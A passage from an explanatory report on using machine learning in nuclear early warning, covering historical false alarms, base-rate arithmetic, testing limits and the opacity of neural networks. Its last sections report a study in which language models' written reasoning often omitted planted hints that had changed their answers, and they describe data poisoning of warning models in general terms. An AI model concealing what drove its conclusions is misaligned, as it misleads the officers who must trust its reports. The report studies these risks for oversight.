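The computer may have passed the alarm directly to the General Staff, since Petrov later recalled being phoned for information. He reported to his superiors that the alarm was false. Forden and colleagues do not say how long the alarm lasted, but it could not have stayed in doubt for long, because Soviet radars would have picked up real warheads about 15 minutes after the satellites detected the launch. The radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today.

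Petrov had decided without waiting for them. His training had led him to expect a massive attack, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He also knew the system well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting its programs, and it had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war alone, despite the popular story. Several command centres stood between his bunker and the political leadership, and the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory before retaliating. His case is still the most relevant of the three to machine learning, because the software misread real sensor data. In the two American cases, the sensors were right, and the false warnings came from the computers and communications links behind them.

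### What one alarm is worth

The officers had good reason to doubt what they saw, even before they had checked it. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the chance that an attack is happening once an alarm has sounded:

P(attack, given an alarm) = P(alarm, given an attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm, given an attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm, given no attack) × P(no attack)]

The formula divides the number of real alarms by the number of all alarms, real and false. P(attack) is the base rate, or how often attacks happen regardless of what the sensors show.

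Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises one false alarm every 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years. This is an excellent sensor. If it raises an alarm today, the chance that an attack is under way is

0.99 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 per cent. The reason is easier to see with whole days. In a million days, which is roughly 2,700 years, there will be one attack, and the sensor will almost certainly report it. There will also be about 100 false alarms. Only one alarm in 101 is real.

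The American system of 1979 and 1980 produced false alarms far more often than once in 27 years. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in about 21 months, or roughly one every 160 days, and none concerned an actual attack. GAO counts a fifth, on 6 June 1980, but Podvig thinks this is a mistake. Using the rate of one every 160 days in the formula lowers the chance that an alarm is real from one in a hundred to about one in 6,000.

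A sensor can be right about what it has detected and still give an officer little evidence of whether there is an attack. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described a conference call he received at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated, "with high confidence", that a submarine had launched a missile which would land off Oregon. The duty officer considered bringing in the defence secretary and the president's national security adviser, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with high confidence, and Odom noted that the report was accurate because the radar was tracking a falling object in space.

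The meaning of a machine-learning classifier's score also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of attacking missiles and harmless events, and it gives a new event a 93 per cent chance of being an attack. That figure is right only where attacks and harmless events are equally common. If the starting chance of an attack is one in a million, the same score means a chance of about one in 75,000. Engineers could correct the score if they knew the base rate of nuclear attack, but nobody knows it.

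### Two sensors, and what they share

The effect of a second sensor is easier to calculate using odds. In the example, the odds of an attack before any alarm are one to a million. An alarm is 9,900 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one (0.99 divided by 0.0001), so it multiplies the odds by 9,900, to about one to a hundred. If a second sensor has the same error rates and fails for entirely unrelated reasons, its alarm multiplies the odds by 9,900 again, to about 98 to one in favour of an attack, or a 99 per cent chance.

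Now suppose that the sensors share a tenth of their false alarms, because one cause sometimes triggers both. In a million days, both sensors will report a false attack on ten days and a real one on one day. The chance that a double alarm is real falls from 99 per cent to 9 per cent. Even if just one false alarm in a hundred has a common cause, that chance is about 50 per cent.

The table adds a crisis, in which the starting chance of an attack is one in a thousand. All the numbers are illustrative.

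| What the sensors report | Chance of attack on a calm day | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, no news yet from the other sensor | 1% | 91% |
| Two alarms, unrelated errors | 99% | More than 99.99% |
| Two alarms, a tenth of false alarms shared | 9% | 99% |
| One alarm, the other sensor working but silent | 0.01% | 9% |

The last row is closest to what officers faced in the American alarms, and it explains how they could be so sure so quickly. It applies only when the sensor that detected nothing has had a chance to see the missiles. In the first minutes after a distant launch, the missiles have not yet come into the radar's view, so a lack of radar detections is not evidence against an attack.

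On these figures, a few minutes used for an independent check are far more useful than a few minutes saved on the first report. On a calm day, instant software could save three minutes, but the president would only learn sooner that the chance of an attack was 1 per cent. Waiting for the radar would either raise that estimate to 99 per cent or lower it to almost zero. Some delays would still be too long when missiles are minutes away.

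The Soviet Union seems to have drawn this conclusion after 1983. Forden and colleagues report that it apparently dedicated a satellite over the Atlantic to monitoring the American missile fields from a very different angle. Both satellites used the same kind of heat sensor, but sunlight could not reflect into both at once.

Software that merges data from the sensors can undo such precautions. Merging has a real benefit, since two faint signals, each too weak to raise an alarm, may together be convincing, and a model with access to all the raw data can detect this where a comparison of two yes-or-no reports cannot. But every data stream then passes through the model. If its own faults made it falsely report a confirmed attack just once in 100,000 days, or about 270 years, this would have the same effect as the shared tenth in the example, and the 99 per cent would again fall to 9. NORAD's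 spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that its computers and communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year.

In 1979 and 1980 officers caught these errors because they could check sensor data that had not gone through the faulty computers. A command could use the kind of data-merging engine that the Defense Innovation Unit wants and still keep this safeguard by having separate teams judge the satellite and radar data before anyone sees the merged result. The safeguard would disappear if the merged result replaced the separate displays, or if the teams judged each sensor's data with models that had learned the same mistakes from the same training data. Podvig imagines the false numbers of 1980 as an assessment produced by a sophisticated AI. He writes that a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD did not know how the AI had reached its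 assessment.

### Why a crisis changes the answer

The jump from 1 per cent to 91 per cent in the table comes entirely from the starting probability, which is the officers' view of how likely an attack was before the alarm. That probability is higher in a crisis, but the sensor is no more accurate and its report is the same.

Wright thinks that fairly low tension in November 1979 made officers more sceptical of the attack shown on their screens, though the National Security Archive describes relations with Moscow as already strained. The archive also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that if the same false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation, officials might have launched bombers or done something more drastic. Bayes' rule gives his argument some support. It would be reasonable for an officer to take a single alarm more seriously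 in a crisis, because the alarm would be more likely to be true.

The 91 per cent figure may be too high, however, because false alarms could also become more common in a crisis. Forces move, sensors pick up unfamiliar activity, and commanders may relax their checks, as the American rules for short-range missile reports allow. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the chance of attack after one alarm would fall to about 50 per cent.

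Petrov had to decide in a year when Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn might be cover for an invasion, so he could take less comfort from the base rate than the Americans could in 1979. But he had another piece of evidence, the small number of missiles detected. Suppose only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few, while nearly all satellite errors would look that small. The odds of a real attack would then be divided by about a hundred, and the 91 per cent would drop to 9. This reasoning made sense for a Soviet officer who expected the United States to strike with hundreds of missiles, but it would be unsafe for a country whose rival has only a few.

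### Where to set the alarm

Warning software needs a threshold for how suspicious an event must look before it raises an alarm. Hart and Goldwater write that the American satellite system compared each heat source with those of earlier Soviet missiles, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. The system had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant reports, and the senators called this balance "a continuing problem".

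A classifier has the same problem in a more explicit form. It gives every event a score, and engineers choose the score above which an event counts as an attack. Lowering this threshold leads to fewer missed attacks but more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect. The table shows three settings of one imaginary sensor, with the middle row taken from the earlier example.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real on a calm day |
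|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000 | One every 3 years | 0.1% |
| Middle | 1 in 100 | One every 27 years | 1% |
| High | 1 in 10 | One every 270 years | 8% |

A single alarm is not reliable enough to justify launching missiles in any row of the table. The high threshold makes alarms more believable, but a rival who knew of it might think a surprise attack had a one-in-ten chance of going unnoticed.

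In most fields, one of the two mistakes does little harm. A smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast is only a nuisance, so manufacturers make it sensitive. The general rule is to act when the chance of the event is higher than C ÷ (C + M), where C is the harm from acting on a false alarm and M is the harm from doing nothing when the event is real. Sending bomber crews to their aircraft needlessly does far less harm than losing the bombers. If it does a hundredth as much, the rule is to send them when the chance of attack is above about 1 per cent, which is the chance after a single alarm on a calm day. This supports Hart and Goldwater's view that SAC's first response on 3 June was prudent.

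In deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, either mistake could be catastrophic. Acting on a false alarm would start a nuclear war that nobody had intended. Missing an attack could mean losing the country's leaders, as well as its bombers and land-based missiles before anyone could use them. But warning does not stop the warheads, so the harm from missing an attack is only the loss that warning would have prevented, which is smaller for a state whose submarines could still retaliate. If a government considers a mistaken launch ten times as bad as a missed attack, it should launch only if the chance of attack is above 91 per cent. In the crisis example, a single alarm from a single sensor raises the chance to almost exactly that level, so even a government this cautious would be close to launching.

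The American conferences had successively higher thresholds, and each level brought in more senior people and allowed more serious action. Officers could therefore call the lowest level readily without lowering the threshold for war. In 1979, according to Hart and Goldwater, they held 1,544 routine missile display conferences, 78 conferences about possible threats to North America, two threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference.

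The other side may notice even the lowest-level steps, a risk that the rule above leaves out. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter after the 1979 alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, which would then appear on American screens. An official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones, according to the National Security Archive. In terms of Bayes' rule, bombers starting their engines in Nebraska would raise a Soviet officer's estimate of the probability of attack before he looked at his own screen.

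Frequent false alarms can also lead operators to miss a real attack. In the Department of Defense memo of June 1980, Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real alarm "to be ignored". A system with a very low alarm threshold might detect every missile and still fail because its operators had learned to dismiss its warnings.

### What a better classifier would have to achieve

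Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while a better classifier could reduce both. If it separated missiles from clouds more cleanly, fewer harmless events would score as high as a real launch, and engineers could choose a threshold that missed fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms. This is the best argument for machine learning in attack warning. In 1983, software that accounted for the sun's position and the satellite's viewing angle might have marked the first bright spot over Montana as suspect. Engineers later changed the Soviet system's hardware and software to filter out reflected sunlight, which they could do because they had worked out what went wrong. Machine learning might find similar patterns that nobody has thought of, provided the training examples contain them.

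Only some false alarms come from misclassifying real objects. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences, two of which involved real objects that a better classifier might have judged correctly: a falling rocket body in October 1979 and a Soviet training launch in March 1980. The same is true of Russia's 1995 alarm over a Norwegian research rocket. The other two conferences arose from test data and a broken chip. Perfect classification of heat signatures would not have prevented either, because the sensors had not reported any missiles.

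AI could help there too, by constantly comparing what the sensors detect with what the command posts display, though this doesn't require machine learning. After June 1980, NORAD added ordinary programs that traced each message through the system and a screen that showed outgoing messages. It also changed its line-checking message so that the message no longer looked like an attack warning. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* records that false events were still occurring in 1985.

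Where a classifier could prevent false alarms, it would have to make them much rarer before an alarm became believable. Better detection barely helps. If the sensor in the example caught 99.99 per cent of attacks instead of 99, an alarm on a calm day would still have only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the sensor could raise only one false alarm in a million days, or about 2,700 years. For a 99 per cent chance, it could raise only one in about 270,000 years. Confirmation by a second sensor with unrelated errors would also give 99 per cent, the same effect as making the first sensor about 10,000 times less prone to false alarms.

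Better detection would be more useful for showing that an attack is *not* happening. In the crisis example, one alarm with the other sensor silent leaves a 9 per cent chance of attack, because a sensor that misses one attack in a hundred might have missed this one. If both sensors missed only one in a thousand, the chance would fall to 1 per cent. That could greatly help a president under pressure to launch, and ruling out an attack is a more modest and more plausible goal than building an alarm that people could trust by itself. For either goal, a government would have to show that the software's error rates were that low, and it could not do so by counting false alarms because that would take 2,700 years.

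## Why a warning algorithm cannot be trained or tested on real attacks

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another, so nobody has a recording of such an attack. Engineers building a machine-learning classifier for early warning could use data from test launches and space launches, but they would have to simulate the attack itself. They also couldn't test the finished model on a real attack, so a government could not measure how often it would miss one.

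### How engineers would build a launch classifier

*A Radial Basis Function Neural Network Approach to Two-Color Infrared Missile Detection* (Chan, 2001), a master's thesis from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, shows the usual steps on a small scale. Chan built a classifier to warn pilots of heat-seeking missiles. An airborne camera had filmed missiles and landscapes in two infrared bands. Two bands help because a rocket's exhaust and a glint of sunlight differ in how bright they are in each.

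Chan took matching pairs of three-by-three-pixel squares from the two bands and labelled 2,000 pairs as missile and 10,000 as background. Chan summarised each pair with four measures of how strongly the centre pixel stood out from its neighbours. A training algorithm then adjusted the network until it scored missiles near 1 and background near 0.

Engineers test a model on data kept out of training, because it can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Chan's network detected every missile in such held-back images, although it missed some if the threshold was too high. Adjusting the threshold could eliminate false alarms.

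These results came from easier conditions than the network would face in war. The missile images came from a desert test range, where the missile was the only strong source of heat. The background images came from a Florida beach and from countryside in the Carolinas and Virginia. Chan lists burning fuel, flares, exploding ordnance and industrial sites as typical causes of false alarms, and beaches and fields contain few of them. Testing the network on more images from the same places would not show how it would perform over a battlefield.

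### Real launches and simulated attacks

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that engineers would have to train launch-detection algorithms on simulated data, because there is no large set of nuclear attacks to learn from. This is too strong for detecting a single missile, because real data on ballistic missile launches exist, as Hruby and Miller (2021) point out in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The plume should look much the same to a satellite whether the missile carries a dummy warhead or a real one. Engineers might still need to add simulated launches, based on the physics of rocket combustion, for missiles that are new or rarely tested.

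An attack would differ from a test in almost every other way. A test usually involves one or a few missiles launched from a known test range. In a large attack, hundreds might rise within minutes from silos that had never launched a missile, during a war in which cities were already burning and the enemy was jamming or destroying sensors. Engineers therefore have real data for detection, but not for the most important part of discrimination, deciding whether launches amount to a nuclear attack.

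A simulator's designer must choose how many missiles an attack includes, where they come from and in what order, and the model learns from those choices. If every simulated attack had hundreds of missiles, the model would probably give a low score to an attack that began with five. Petrov also assumed in 1983 that a real attack would be large, but he could state that assumption and a colleague could have challenged it. In a trained model, it would be spread across thousands or millions of parameters. A model trained on simulated attacks might also have made the 1979 alarm worse, because NORAD's test scenario was the kind of data it would have learned to recognise as an attack.

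For other targets, engineers can measure how well simulated images replace real ones. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (Liiv, Soodla and colleagues, 2026) compares training on 20,000 synthetic images with training on 100 real ones, using three families of detector built to find small drones in images from heat cameras. All were tested on 3,000 other real images. In two of the three families, the synthetic images alone never beat the 100 real ones. Training on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards worked better than using the real ones alone. The third family scored 0.012 out of 1 with the real images alone and 0.352 with both.

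The synthetic drones had realistic shapes, but their heat was too even. A measure of sharp changes in brightness was more than four times higher in the real drones. The simulation also did not reproduce the way thermal cameras automatically adjust their contrast, and drones looked different from one camera to another.

Liiv and colleagues did not try to model heat with physical accuracy, and a defence ministry could probably simulate missile plumes much better. Other researchers have had good results with synthetic images alone, for example in recognising ships. But Liiv and colleagues could find the faults in their simulation because they had real drones to compare it with. Nobody could make that comparison for a nuclear attack, so a simulator could have equally serious faults without its designers knowing.

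Nuclear intelligence has a milder version of this problem. Satellites can photograph mobile launchers often, but nearly all the photographs show peacetime routine or exercises. McDonnell and colleagues warn that a model trained mostly on peacetime data may misjudge what the same action means in a war. For example, a model might have learned to treat a massive cyberattack as grounds for a nuclear response. But in a war that had already killed thousands of people, an enemy that chose a cyberattack over a missile strike might be trying to de-escalate. SIPRI adds that there have been few nuclear crises to learn from, especially in a world with several rival nuclear powers like today's.

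### High confidence in unfamiliar events

Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. Hruby and Miller describe the result as "brittle failure," in which a system that had worked well fails badly in a situation it was not trained for.

It would help if a model's confidence score always fell when the input was strange, but it often does not. In many models, the score depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between two classes, regardless of whether the training data contained anything similar. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier uses only the contrast between a bright spot and its surroundings. In the training data, clouds have a contrast of 1 to 2 and missiles have a contrast of 4 to 6. A simple model might convert contrast into a score like this:

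score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × (contrast − 3)))

The model gives a spot with a contrast of 3 a score of 50 per cent, and one with a contrast of 5 a score of 98 per cent. A gas pipeline explosion might produce a spot with a contrast of 12, twice as high as any missile in the training data. The model would give it a score above 99.99999 per cent, higher than for any of those missiles.

Chan's type of network has the opposite weakness. It adds up contributions from reference points placed among the training examples, and each contribution shrinks quickly with distance. With a single reference point at a contrast of 5 and a width of 2, the pipeline explosion would score e^(−(12 − 5)² ÷ 2²), or about 0.000005. The network would correctly reject the explosion, but it would also reject a new type of missile that was equally bright. The same unfamiliar reading could therefore produce a confident false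 alarm in one model and a confident miss in another.

Engineers can test whether scores are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten events scored at 90 per cent really are missiles, but only for events like those they have collected. They can also add a check that flags any input far from the training data. That would help with the pipeline, but it would probably flag the opening minutes of a nuclear war too. Officers would then still have to make a judgment, having learned from the software only that it had no good basis for one.

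False signals can be an obstacle even in fields with many real examples and much lower stakes. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation*, a 2025 remote-sensing paper, reports that false signals had so far prevented the use of fully automated systems to find gas plumes in aircraft and satellite images.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a model runs for n days without a false alarm. If the true chance of a false alarm on any day is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The usual method is to find the value of p that would leave only a 5 per cent chance of such a run. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so

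p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of at least one false alarm during the trial would have been more than 95 per cent.

The good sensor in the earlier example raised one false alarm every 10,000 days. To show that a new model was at least as good, a government would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. One false alarm in that time would lengthen the trial to about 130 years.

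| False-alarm rate to rule out | Clean days needed | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|
| More than one in 160 days (the rate of American threat assessment conferences in 1979–80) | 480 | 16 months |
| More than one in 1,000 days | 3,000 | 8 years |
| More than one in 10,000 days | 30,000 | 82 years |
| More than one in a million days | 3,000,000 | 8,200 years |

Replaying old recordings could shorten the wait. If an air force had kept 20 years of raw satellite data, it could run a new model on all of it much faster than real time. If the model raised no false alarms, the upper limit on its false alarm rate would be about one every seven years. But data from older satellites may differ from a new satellite's data, as the drone images differed between cameras. Engineers might also correct the model after each false alarm and replay the same recordings, and the recordings would then no longer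 provide an independent test.

The calculation assumes that future days will be like the days in the trial. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 depended on the sun's position on one night in September, so a trial held only in summer might not have revealed the fault.

The problem is worse for missed attacks. To show that a model misses no more than 1 per cent of attacks, a government would need to test it on about 300 attacks, and the model would have to detect them all. Rockets now carry satellites into orbit more than 200 times a year, so engineers could soon collect data on 300 launches, but the result would apply only to launches like those. There are no nuclear attacks to test on, so a government cannot calculate an upper limit on the share a model would miss this way.

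A computer could simulate three million attacks, and if the model detected them all, its miss rate inside the simulation would be below one in a million. Its miss rate for real attacks would also depend on how realistic the simulator was. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the simulator left out something that would make the model miss half of all real attacks, the overall chance of a miss would be about 2.5 per cent, however many attacks were simulated. That is 25 times the one-in-a-thousand miss rate that made two sensors so useful for ruling out an attack in the earlier crisis example.

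### Deliberate tampering

These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to cause an error. Hruby and Miller describe two ways to cause one. An adversary can corrupt the training data so that the model learns mistakes, or design inputs that the finished model will misclassify. An intruder might also alter the software. A model that fails in one case in a million could pass its tests and rarely fail in ordinary use, but a rival who knew about the fault could try to produce that case on the day of an attack.

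A rival would have to learn a lot about a secret system to manipulate it, and intruders can tamper with older software too. But machine learning gives them another target, the training data, and Hruby and Miller note that corrupted data are often hard to notice until the model makes a mistake. According to SIPRI, making a model more resistant to manipulation often makes it worse at detecting new kinds of threat. This is a serious drawback because a real attack would itself be new.

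A nuclear rival trying to deceive a warning algorithm would gain most from hiding an attack, since a false alarm could lead to a missile strike on its own cities. But Horowitz notes that third parties might also try to deceive the algorithm, and some of them might want to cause a false alarm.

### Certifying software that changes

The United States puts new warning software through several stages of approval. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes a 2016 test of new ground software for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main American missile-warning satellites. For 80 days, Air Force testers evaluated the new software while the old system kept running. They observed how it handled real events, replayed recordings of earlier events and fed it simulated sensor data. Officials first had to accredit the simulations as suitable for the test. Air Force Space Command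 accepted the software that December.

Strategic Command, which relies on the warnings, also has a role in approving the system. When the Air Force brought in an earlier part of SBIRS, Space Command's acceptance came before a separate certification by Strategic Command (SatNews, 2008). A test can also delay acceptance. After a 2012 test, DOT&E sent the Air Force a classified report that contributed to its decision to hold a second trial of about a month before accepting the system.

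Machine learning makes testing harder. Testers cannot try every possible input, so they try some and infer how the system will behave on the rest. The Department of Defense's research and engineering office explains that this works only when testers can describe the limits of the system's performance, and that this is difficult for machine learning because it lacks an underlying theory. The office adds that such systems keep changing, so testing has to continue after the armed forces start using them.

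A government could freeze a model once it had passed its tests, but the model would become outdated as rivals built new missiles. Retraining it to recognise one new missile could alter many parameters at once, which could change its scores for other objects. In a rule-based program, engineers can often change one rule and work out which results it affects. After retraining a model, they would need to repeat much of the testing, and strictly speaking the count of clean days would start again.

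Warning software may also start to change more often. One major version of the SBIRS software was tested in 2016, and the Air Force accepted the next in August 2019, more than two and a half years later. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, says the modular design of its newer warning software, FORGE, will allow faster development, though its announcement does not mention AI.

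The Pentagon has begun to adapt its rules. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, and its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers continuous testing, tests against an adversary and certification for particular tasks. With certification by task, officials could approve a model to flag faulty sensors but not to judge whether an attack had begun.

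*Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that Pentagon testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI. The government later reorganised the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, GAO found that the reorganisation made weapons more likely to reach the forces with undocumented faults. GAO had not found a case in which this had happened.

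SIPRI cites researchers at Russia's defence ministry who consider the poor robustness and transparency of current models a major constraint on using AI in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. Chinese defence experts also say that their armed forces cannot yet build AI that is trustworthy enough. This is some of the better evidence that technical doubts contribute to states' hesitation, though these are experts' views and do not show what either government has decided.

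### Whether simulations and parallel trials are enough

Supporters of AI can reply that nobody tested the existing systems on a real attack either, and that no country would have a warning system if such a test were required. DOT&E reported that in the 2019 test of SBIRS, the Air Force could not simulate some of the newer threats and the software fell short on some measures. The Air Force accepted it seven weeks after the test ended.

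This is a good reason not to demand proof from AI that no other system could provide. But rule-based software depends less on examples. Engineers can use physics to work out how a hot object on a ballistic path should look, then trace what the program would do with it, although they can overlook something, as the Soviet designers did with reflected sunlight.

Simulation already works in some fields where real tests are rare or dangerous, but it has been less successful in missile defence, which is closer to early warning. According to DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report*, a simulator supplied the last 42 per cent of the F-35 fighter's required trials, with more modern threats and in greater numbers than any test range could offer. Engineers could, however, compare that simulator with a real F-35 in flight. DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2025 again listed realistic threats and accredited simulations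 with well-understood limits among the top five challenges for American missile defence.

The most practical suggestion is to run a model beside the existing system without giving it any authority, as the Air Force did with its new software in 2016. Engineers could safely count false alarms and investigate every case in which the two systems disagreed. But if the warning teams could see the model's output, it might affect their judgment, and if the output were hidden, engineers would not learn how the teams would use it.

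A parallel trial would also be slow. Ten years without a false alarm would show only that the model's average rate was no more than about one every three years, which is the rate at the most sensitive setting in the earlier table of thresholds. Unless a nuclear war broke out, the trial would provide no evidence about missed attacks.

Machine learning is better suited to narrow tasks with plenty of real data, such as recognising sunlight on clouds, falling rocket bodies and failing sensors. Engineers could collect thousands of examples in a few years and use real test launches to check that the model did not dismiss missiles as harmless. They could not train or test a model in this way to judge whether a group of launches is the start of a nuclear war, however long they collected data.

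## Opacity and the problem of acting on an unexplained warning

A government that cannot test a warning model on real attacks might still trust it if experts understood how it reached each result. However, engineers would most likely use a neural network, which makes it difficult for users and engineers to see why the system gave a particular output. This problem is known as opacity.

### What engineers can and cannot read

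The owner of a neural network can inspect all of its calculations, which are a long chain of simple sums. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds up the results and passes on the total if it is high enough. If a network receives heat images of 64 by 64 pixels and has 1,000 units in its first layer, that layer alone has about four million weights. An engineer can print every weight in the network, redo every sum and get the same score. But no single weight stands for "plume" or "cloud", and the same weights help to score both.

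Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, contrasts rule-based programs, whose steps engineers can in principle follow, with advanced machine-learning systems, whose numerical parameters act as the rules. People who examine these parameters generally cannot turn them back into understandable rules.

Some systems are more opaque than others. Chan's missile classifier used only four measures of each patch of an image, so an engineer could plot how its score changed with each one. Failures in older systems can also be hard to explain. When NORAD's live screens showed a false attack in 1979, its staff established that it came from test data but never learned how the data got there. In 1980, they traced the false numbers to a single chip. But if a neural network mistook a cloud for a missile, there might be no broken part to find, because every weight would be as training had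 left it.

### Three minutes to question a verdict

Suppose a watch officer's screen shows "missile, 93 per cent" shortly after a satellite detects a heat source. On Blair's timetable, the warning team has about three minutes to report its confidence. The table lists what the officer would want to know and what existing tools could supply.

| What the officer needs to know | What a tool could supply | Main weakness |
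|---|---|---|
| Which sensor does the warning depend on? | The score with each sensor's data left out | Models can give odd results when data are missing |
| Which features of the data raised the score? | Feature attribution, often a coloured map of the image | The map may not match what really affected the score |
| What harmless event would look the same? | Similar training examples, or the smallest change that would reverse the verdict | The examples cover only events that engineers thought to collect |
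| Did the training data contain anything like this? | A measure of distance from the training data | It would probably flag a real nuclear attack as well |

Software could prepare all this in advance and display it within seconds, but the officer would still have to interpret it and decide whether to believe it. That decision should depend on whether the explanation is faithful, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines as reporting what the model does rather than what a person would do with the same input. An unfaithful explanation could be worse than none, because a map that highlighted the bright plume would make the officer more confident in the high score even if the score came from a reflection at the edge of the image.

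### How accurate the explanations are

The simplest kind of feature attribution masks part of an image and runs the model again:

importance of a region = score for the whole image − score with the region masked

Suppose masking the bright spot lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.40. The spot's importance is the difference, 0.53. If masking a nearby cloud lowers the score only to 0.91, the cloud's importance is 0.02. Other methods estimate each pixel's contribution by working backwards through the network's calculations instead of masking parts of the image.

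Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, examined five explanation methods on three collections of satellite images. In one image, a model identified farmland with a score of 0.90. When the researchers covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, the score rose to 0.99, which by the method's formula meant that the covered land had counted against the correct answer. The score probably rose because a black rectangle is unlike anything in the training images. The researchers add that a value of zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image, which would be a problem for infrared warning satellites. They also cite a scene with five aeroplanes in which another popular method, Grad-CAM, highlighted only one. An officer who used a Grad-CAM map to see how many missiles a warning was based on could be badly misled.

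Standard measures of an explanation's faithfulness are not very dependable either. Klotz and colleagues gave two of them reliability scores of 0.56 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The underlying problem is that nobody has a correct explanation to compare with.

One way round this is to change something inside a model and observe the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using film reviews and GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They used a second network to split part of the model's internal activity into 32,768 features, which researchers hope correspond to recognisable ideas, and scored the features by importance using three attribution methods. They altered 116 of the features one at a time and measured how far each change shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

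The three explanation methods agreed moderately to strongly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But their correlation with the size of the measured effects was 0.28 at best. An officer therefore has little more reason to trust an explanation when several tools give the same one.

In another test, the researchers added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, or deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, and checked whether the methods could identify which features had changed. The methods scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. If warning models had the same weakness, their explanations would be least useful for identifying missing evidence. Officers relied on missing evidence in 1979 and 1980, when the satellites and radars had detected nothing. But a small text model is very different from a warning system,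 so engineers would have to test for this weakness before assuming it.

Explanation tools have done better at helping engineers find faults after the event. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment that added a small patch to some of the dog photographs in a training set. As the share of dogs with the patch rose, the model relied on it more and made more mistakes about ships that carried the same patch. The paper's method traces a mistake back to the parts of the training images that contributed to it, and it pointed to the patch more often as the share rose. Engineers investigating a real false alarm would not know what they were looking for, as the experimenters did.

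### Explanations in words

A language model can give its reasons in plain English, and many now write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer, which seems to be what a watch officer needs. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether this reasoning mentions what changed a model's answer. Twelve models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with planted hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation.

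Across 41,832 runs, written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 per cent of those cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. The rate was 53.9 per cent when the hint was a professor's opinion and 35.5 per cent when it was a supposed earlier answer. If an analyst in a command post told a model that a general already suspected an attack, the model might agree with the general and give other reasons.

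A commander would also probably read only the conclusion. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. A command could reduce this problem by keeping the full reasoning and having someone read it, if time allowed.

The percentages depend heavily on the test. A second method of grading the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 experiment Young cites, reported 39 per cent for the model DeepSeek-R1. Young reported 74.8 per cent for the same model, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. A government that wanted to require, say, 95 per cent faithfulness would first have to decide how to measure it.

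*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) checked models' explanations against their behaviour. Ten models labelled a text, then edited it as little as possible so that their own label would change. An explanation counted as faithful if the model gave the edited text a different label. Faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When models had to identify the key evidence before editing, their edits matched human explanations better but were less faithful.

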